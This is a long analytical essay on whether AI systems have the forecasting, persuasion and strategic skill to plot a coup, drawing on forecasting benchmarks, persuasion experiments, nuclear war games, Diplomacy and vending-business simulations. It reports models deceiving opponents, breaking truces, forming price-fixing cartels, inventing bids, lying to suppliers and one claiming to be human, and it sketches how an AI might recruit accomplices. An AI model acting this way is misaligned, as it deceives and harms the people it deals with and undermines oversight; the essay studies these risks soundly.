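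The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the forecasters are equally accurate.

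### Is the parity real?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems kept improving while the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. Today's systems and the 2024 superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute can compare them only by estimating how hard each question was. It acknowledged that this method becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

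Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post thought the comparison was unfair to the AI because it set a single model against the median forecast of a group of experts, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members.

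The more serious objection is that a model can look skilled by copying the market price, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters, nearly all AI systems, with the market. Of these, 442 did reliably worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after a correction for multiple tests.

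That comparison is slightly harsher than it sounds. It uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the question. Dominus also worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the older price. These are the scores on market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
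| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better by repeating the market price as their forecasts. Cassi and the superforecasters improved on the price, but both started from other people's work. An AI planning a coup would have no market price for whether the defence minister will resist, so results obtained without a price are more relevant. However, the test models are much simpler than Cassi, and nobody has published Cassi's score without the price.

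### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

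For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, the bots typically gave it about 49%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
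| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. If the teams were equally good, a gap of 0.26 or more in either direction would occur about 94% of the time. The best individual humans still did better than the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

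The bots showed no steady improvement for four seasons and then nearly caught up, so a trend line drawn in mid-2025 would have been badly wrong. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later he had to change his mind, and he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. He called such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

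### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In summer 2026 the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus had seen the same pattern in spring, when the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse until the decline levelled off at about fifty bots.

Averaging, like voting, removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If s is the shared error and v is the variance of the individual errors, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

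s² + v/n

If ten good bots share an error of 5 percentage points and have individual errors of about 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 6 points. If 274 weaker bots share an error of 10 points and have individual errors of about 20 points, their average will typically be off by about 10 points, and adding another thousand like them would barely change this.

Human crowds can behave differently from groups of bots. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier Metaculus analysis in which all the forecasters together consistently beat groups of the best five to thirty. Perhaps people make more varied mistakes than bots that run on a few similar models and read the same news.

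This is only indirect evidence about Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AIs. Copies of one excellent model would include no weak members to lower the average, but they would share most of their errors.

Metaculus could also choose its ten best bots only because it had scored them on nearly 200 other questions. An AI group choosing its best coup planners would have no such record. It could pick the AIs that scored best on ordinary political questions and hope that the skill carried over, much as armies promote officers who did well in peacetime.

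### What the contests leave out

Forecasters in these contests predict events without trying to influence them. A bot may be good at estimating whether a minister will resign this month, but a misaligned AI plotting to remove her needs to know what would *make* her resign. On the other hand, the AI can adjust its plan after a bad forecast.

The contests also favour questions that research can answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, argues that effective search is perhaps the most important part of forecasting. De Neufville now thinks hard-to-explain human judgment matters less than he used to think, because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This is good evidence for the sufficiency reply, since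 fast research is substituting for judgment. Fast research helps less with what people keep to themselves, such as whether an officer would join a mutiny, though an AI with access to officers' email might find out.

Nobody in the contests is trying to fool the bots specifically, but there are signs that an attempt would work. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models on events after their training data ended. Giving them news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects but worsened them in others, where they gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or lost track of the question's exact meaning. A government that suspected an AI was reading the news could plant rumours to mislead it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which studied forecasts during an unfolding war, cites earlier research that found nearly the opposite problem, with models changing their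 forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. A model could have both faults, but newer models may have less of either.

After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, reports that its Superforecasters barely changed their estimates and were right. An AI that the Financial Times tested on Federal Reserve decisions relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. An AI that follows the market will also repeat the market's mistakes. The Superforecasters' result is only weak evidence that people can resist misleading signals, because Good Judgment chose an example of its own success.

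Despite these gaps, the best AI systems are about as accurate as excellent human forecasters over a few months when the relevant facts are mostly public, and most officials are probably not excellent forecasters. Optimists can therefore no longer say that AI is generally poor at judging complex events. They now have to base their argument on longer horizons, secrets and opponents who respond. But matching excellent forecasters does not give AI an advantage over them, and defenders can use the same bots.

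AI systems can also get feedback on their forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) set out to train language models on forecasting at a large scale with reinforcement learning. Thousands of new outcomes become available for scoring every month. This fits the argument's first premise, that skill grows with feedback, but the third premise, that AI systems get little feedback, no longer holds for short-range forecasting.

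### More than a year ahead

Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets at different times before an outcome. Some models beat the market further from the event, but the market overtook them near the end because it reacted faster to news. So AI forecasters don't always do worse relative to markets as the horizon grows, but most prediction markets settle in far less time than a multi-year plan takes.

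ForecastBench collects forecasts for dates up to ten years away, but the comparison with humans in the original paper stops at 180 days. The three-year forecasts from the 2024 human round come due in 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034, by which time the models that made them will be long obsolete.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) gives multi-year figures, but they deserve little weight. Human accuracy on geopolitical questions fell from 68.4% at one year to 54.2% at five, and GPT-4's fell from 64.1% to 49.8%. The paper's own system did best at every range. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so none of its five-year forecasts could have been checked by 2026. The test presumably used past events, which may have been in its training data. If the numbers were sound, they would suggest that humans and AI lose accuracy at about the same rate. They would also be slight evidence against diminishing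 returns to skill, since the gap between the best and worst forecasters hardly narrowed as the forecasts got longer.

Developers could avoid waiting for events to happen by training a model only on text written before 2021 and asking it about events up to 2026. They could write thousands of questions, but these would all cover the same pandemic and the same wars, so the outcomes would not be independent.

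## Experiments: persuading people

A plotter who correctly forecasts that a general will stay loyal still has to change the general's mind. The optimistic argument assumes that AI systems get little feedback on persuasion, which is true of only some kinds. In *opinion change*, an AI chats with someone for ten minutes about a topic such as rent control, and a researcher asks for the person's opinion before and after, so feedback is immediate. In *durable recruitment*, an AI turns an officer into an ally who keeps a secret for months and risks prison, despite warnings from his colleagues, his wife and perhaps another AI. Feedback on whether the recruitment succeeded may not come until the officer has to act.

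### What one conversation can do

Researchers can measure opinion change on a large scale. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults who chatted with one of 19 AI models. The chats covered 707 political issues. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive chat. A month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

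The effect was smaller when the subject was a presidential election. Before the 2024 vote, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this remained a month later. The commentary puts the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Chats about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than ten points. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

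*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in short written debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. Human debaters gained no detectable benefit from the same details. The experiment measured opinions only right after the debate, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

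In the Science experiments, personal information added less than half a point. The two results may differ because Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. This left little room for presenting many facts, which was the most effective strategy in the Science experiments.

### Training on measured persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues used their scores to make models more persuasive. First they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no detectable difference. They then trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This added 2.3 points for openly available models. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about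 9 and matched a much larger OpenAI model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for picking the best one to help much.

This supports the optimist's first premise, that skill grows with feedback. But it counts against the third, that AI systems get little feedback on strategy, because the whole process took a few months and used ordinary survey participants.

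Choosing replies by their predicted effect also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, a senior author of the work, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of good evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

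The false claims don't seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy doesn't hurt the AI in a ten-minute chat, but over a year an opponent could check its claims and use the false ones to discredit it. An AI trained on quick feedback may therefore learn habits that would hurt it in a longer contest.

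### AI against expert persuaders

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000. Each group's effect below is in points out of 100, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

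| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching was a small test of whether people learn persuasion from feedback. Each debater reread their earlier conversations, about twenty in all, with notes on how far each conversation had moved the listener and what the AI would have written instead. Debaters improved by about one point, which may have been chance. Twenty noisy results are too few for anyone to learn much from. By comparison, the reply-choosing model in the Science experiments had more than 56,000.

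The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Barak and Edelman's doubt that more intelligence brings much more persuasive power therefore looks partly right, since the AI only matched good debaters under those limits. But it won without them, which supports the sufficiency reply, because speed and volume made up for the lack of greater skill. Those advantages would help less with a general who insists on meeting in person or reads only the first paragraph.

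When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An AI that persuaded an officer could therefore not count on his support months later unless it kept persuading him.

### From opinions to actions

The same researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

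There is more evidence on petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the first study, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral subject. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

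The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although 15 data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. So a developer who trained an AI on stated opinions might teach it little about moving people to act. But signatures are also quick to count, so a developer could train on them instead.

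The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI that wanted human help might therefore do better to look for people with a grievance, like Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala, than to try to convert loyal people. Still, signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, and the researchers describe the actions they measured as requiring relatively little of participants.

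### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A conspirator might instead try to persuade someone slowly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

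The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion moved answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved them by 21.

Much of the problem was raising the subject. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was trying to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never heard the argument. For those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. People with more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as people with few, but their opinions moved no further. Users of the persuading chatbot were also more likely than users of the ordinary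 version to call it biased, and less inclined to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it for persuasion, so a determined company might do better. An AI that helps a minister write policy would easily find chances to persuade, because the minister would ask for its opinion every day. The experiment is therefore better evidence about secretly influencing the public than about an adviser influencing one powerful person.

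The small effect also makes slow persuasion hard to learn. By the inverse-square rule for trials, detecting the covert effect takes about 110 times as many people as detecting the open one, and each person's trial lasts eight weeks. However, records of repeated contact are becoming available. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation between AI models and 770 Italian adults, who returned for four rounds and reported after each round how far the AI had persuaded them.

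### Listeners who have been warned

In most of these experiments nobody argued against the AI, whereas an officer deciding whether to join a coup would hear plenty of objections. Warnings are the simplest form of opposition to test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when they saw a label marking the content as AI-generated. Nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points when the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose.

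A less specific warning can also make an AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants only that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that a model may then present one side of an issue. Across their two experiments, warnings cut the AI's effect by about 48%, and revealing which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that an AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

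These are large reductions for a few sentences of text, but about half of the effect remains. Participants also read the warning just before the chat, and it may work less well on someone who has seen the same notice every day for a year.

Another AI could argue back or watch for manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a "warden", a second AI that oversees a user's conversation with an AI that may be trying to manipulate them, and notes that proposals for countermeasures are rare. If AI persuades mainly by producing facts faster than a person can, an equally fast AI arguing the other side should remove much of the advantage. It could also check the claims, which listeners do badly. In the contest with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. But the officer would have to let the warden read his messages, and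 an AI recruiting him for a coup would presumably ask him not to.

### Winning an ally

The premise that persuaders get little feedback is therefore wrong for opinion change, and probably for small actions such as signing a petition. It still holds for durable recruitment, on which the experiments provide very little evidence. No ethics committee would let researchers test which arguments persuade officers to mutiny, for example.

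Recruitment also depends more on finding out what a particular person wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. The right facts depend on what the target already knows and cares about. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human players did moderately well. Yet when the targets were people, o3 persuaded them better than human players did, most clearly when it could see what they knew and wanted. Rhetoric apparently works on people even when the persuader hasn't understood them. Newer models may be better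 than o3 at asking the right questions.

People can learn durable persuasion without a laboratory. Romance fraudsters spend months persuading victims to send them their savings, often while relatives and banks warn the victims to stop. They get very clear feedback when a victim transfers money. An AI used for fraud could learn from thousands of such cases. The skill might not carry over completely to recruiting mutineers, because fraud victims think they are helping someone they love, while a mutineer knows he is risking prison.

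Making many attempts helps an AI less here than in hacking. Suppose an AI approaches a million people, of whom one in 100,000 would take a serious risk for it and one in 1,000 would report it. It gains ten accomplices, and the authorities receive a thousand reports. The AI could reduce the danger by starting with harmless requests and gradually asking for more, a method that worked well for petitions. It would learn something about the person from each small request, at little risk. But eventually it would have to ask for something that reveals the plan.

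## Experiments: war games, negotiation and running a business

A plotter who can forecast events and persuade people still has to combine those skills in a plan and revise it as others react. Researchers test this by having AI models play long games or run businesses in which rivals, suppliers and customers respond to the models' actions.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The first war games with language models were short. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models.

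In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a much longer contest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In 12 games the scenario set a deadline, and the others could run to 40 turns.

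These are the wins in games between different models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. When the scenario specified the turn on which it would otherwise be defeated, it escalated sharply and usually won. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so 12 games are too few to establish whether they do. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have affected the results.

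In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

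Some of this apparently terrible judgment, such as never making concessions, may be a sensible response to the rules, which gave territory to the more aggressive side in proportion to the gap between the two sides' moves. The game is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models would start a nuclear war, and better evidence about how well they deceive and read an opponent.

Claude deceived its opponents skilfully. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

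The models usually forecast one another well. On a scale up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But some of their worst errors came at the end of a game, when they mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted that its opponent habitually did less than it threatened and predicted a conventional mobilisation for the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat and did not carry it out. Claude, one turn from the end and close to total victory, treated this as a sign of weakening resolve, and then lost to a much larger threat.

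As the optimist would expect, the models predicted well while an opponent's past behaviour was a good guide, and badly when the opponent made a final move unlike any before it. But this error hurt the side that relied on the record, and its opponent won. People who watch a well-behaved AI for years and then have to guess what it will do with real power would be in Gemini's position. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned its surprise or changed its behaviour only when the deadline came.

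No humans played, so the results measure the models' skill only relative to one another. The game also gave the models a short list of moves and a description of the stakes, while an AI plotting in the real world would have to work out both.

### Diplomacy and bargaining

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. It is hard to win without allies, but promises are not binding and all players reveal their moves at once. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people in 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built it, reported that it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

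Cicero had far more feedback than any foreign minister has had. Its developers trained its language model on tens of thousands of human games, including the players' messages, and connected it to a separate planning program that had improved through self-play. When Wongkamjan and colleagues studied two dozen further games in 2024, they found that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. This is a small example of the sufficiency reply, although Diplomacy players can calculate tactics exactly.

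Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. The larger models did best, and the smaller ones played adequately. These models had learned from text and other tasks, so their play is evidence against the premise that strategic skill can come only from feedback on strategy. But playing adequately against other AI models is a much lower standard than Cicero met against people.

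It also helps to know whether a model loses because it plans badly or because it handles the other players badly. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested the two separately in OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and o1. Each model first played Diplomacy without negotiation against neighbours that never attacked, and later played against up to four other AI players. The inclusion of such an easy first stage suggests that researchers expected little of models in early 2025.

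Anthropic's *Project Deal* set up a market in the company's chat system, where AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings without going back to their owners for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Goods changed hands in only one version, and in two versions everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. A company that runs markets in parallel can compare the deals, so feedback on bargaining doesn't have to stay scarce.

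### A simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, released Vending-Bench in 2025. A model starts with a little money and a simulated vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. The first models often lost track of what they were doing. One Claude model treated the business as closed and, when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Even so, according to IntuitionLabs, models from 2025 beat the human baseline of $844.

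The second version is harder. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, it lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs. These are the scores of successive Anthropic models:

| Model | Month | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about $5,000 |
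| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | $5,787 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $5,680 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |

Anthropic reported the first two figures when it released Opus 4.6. The website Agentpedia took the next two from an Anthropic system card, which describes a new model's tests. The last figure, a record, comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That article describes models competing with one another, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the others.

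Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly six times Opus 5's balance. It calculated what is possible in the simulation, and an ordinary person might earn far less.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) offers some explanation for the drop after Opus 4.6. It compares Opus 4.8 with its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7, which did much better. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership", more than its average final balance. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In a version with competitors, it priced Coke well above theirs and kept the price there after sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning".

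Some of this was probably a memory problem. A model can hold only so much text at once, and when it runs out of room it must summarise its notes and discard the rest. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to summarise more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs told it to think less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. But poor memory doesn't explain everything. In a post that Backlist reproduced, a co-founder of Andon Labs noted that, according to its system card, the model was also weak against adversarial agents, which is a more strategic failing.

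Opus 4.8 also lied and schemed less than the models before it, but its honesty probably wasn't what held it back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers and proposing price-fixing, and still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting.

Although Vending-Bench covers a year, it mainly tests whether a model can keep a long task in order and notice when it is being cheated. The model gets constant feedback, because charging too much reduces the next day's sales. Opus 4.8's expensive Coke counts against the optimist's first premise, because it shows that a model can be a poor strategist even when feedback is plentiful. The feedback was clear, and the model reasoned its way to ignoring it.

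### Truces and betrayals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Manton Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for most of the market.

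TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented rival bids to get lower prices from suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so the more ruthless model did not do better.

Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that AIs would cooperate against humans, and these results are relevant to whether they would. Models readily form alliances, but they also quickly betray their allies when they gain from it. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 set up price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even copies of the same model can turn on each other, as Payne's two copies of Claude did when they fought to a decisive result in seven turns. In all these cases, though, researchers had told the models to beat one another. AIs that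 wanted the same outcome would have less reason to betray each other.

Betrayal also has fewer consequences in the Arena than in real life. The rivals keep no memory of earlier runs, so none of them refuses to deal with Sol because of a past betrayal. Researchers can also rerun the whole year as often as they like. A coup plotter would have only one attempt and would have to live with the consequences of every broken promise.

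The models often recognize that the experiments are simulated. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to join a cartel, apparently because it suspected that the simulation would punish it for joining. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid with real money, so its dishonesty and its mistakes may not carry over to real situations.

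### Shops with real customers

Real shops avoid that problem. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to a little under $800. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought most of its failures had clear fixes.

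It was partly right. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* confirms that the shop had become profitable. People could still manipulate it, and it still made legal mistakes. It was once ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

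Futurism describes a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's offices, where the journalists were harder customers. The shop started with $1,000 and had a second AI as its chief executive. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. Adding an AI supervisor evidently doesn't help much if people can fool the supervisor too.

AI agents did better at ordinary trade. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with combined sales of more than $14,000. The agents made all the business decisions, though people helped with restocking.

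A real shop can show how an AI copes when people try tricks that no programmer anticipated. But each shop runs only once, with its own customers and helpers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in Project Vend came from better models and how much from better tools. The stakes are also tiny, so an employee who wants a discount on a tungsten cube will give up sooner than a government fighting for survival.

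### Strategic and technical skill compared

Fable 5 is the clearest example of a technically strong model that plans badly. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its models have helped defenders secure critical software and suggested new hypotheses in biology. Fable 5 scored 61.7% on Toolathlon, which tests work with many software tools, against 59.9% for Opus 4.8. It also set a record on Andon Labs' own Blueprint-Bench, which involves drawing accurate floor plans from photographs of a flat. Yet it finished last of three in the Arena, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Extra thinking didn't help, and a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than maximum effort.

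By September 2026, AI models were close to the maximum scores on technical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skill. Opus 5's record on Vending-Bench was about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could earn. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the mathematics test has a fixed top score and the $63,000 is an estimate. The trend is more informative. Anthropic's vending scores more than doubled over about eight months, but two new models in a row did worse than an older one.

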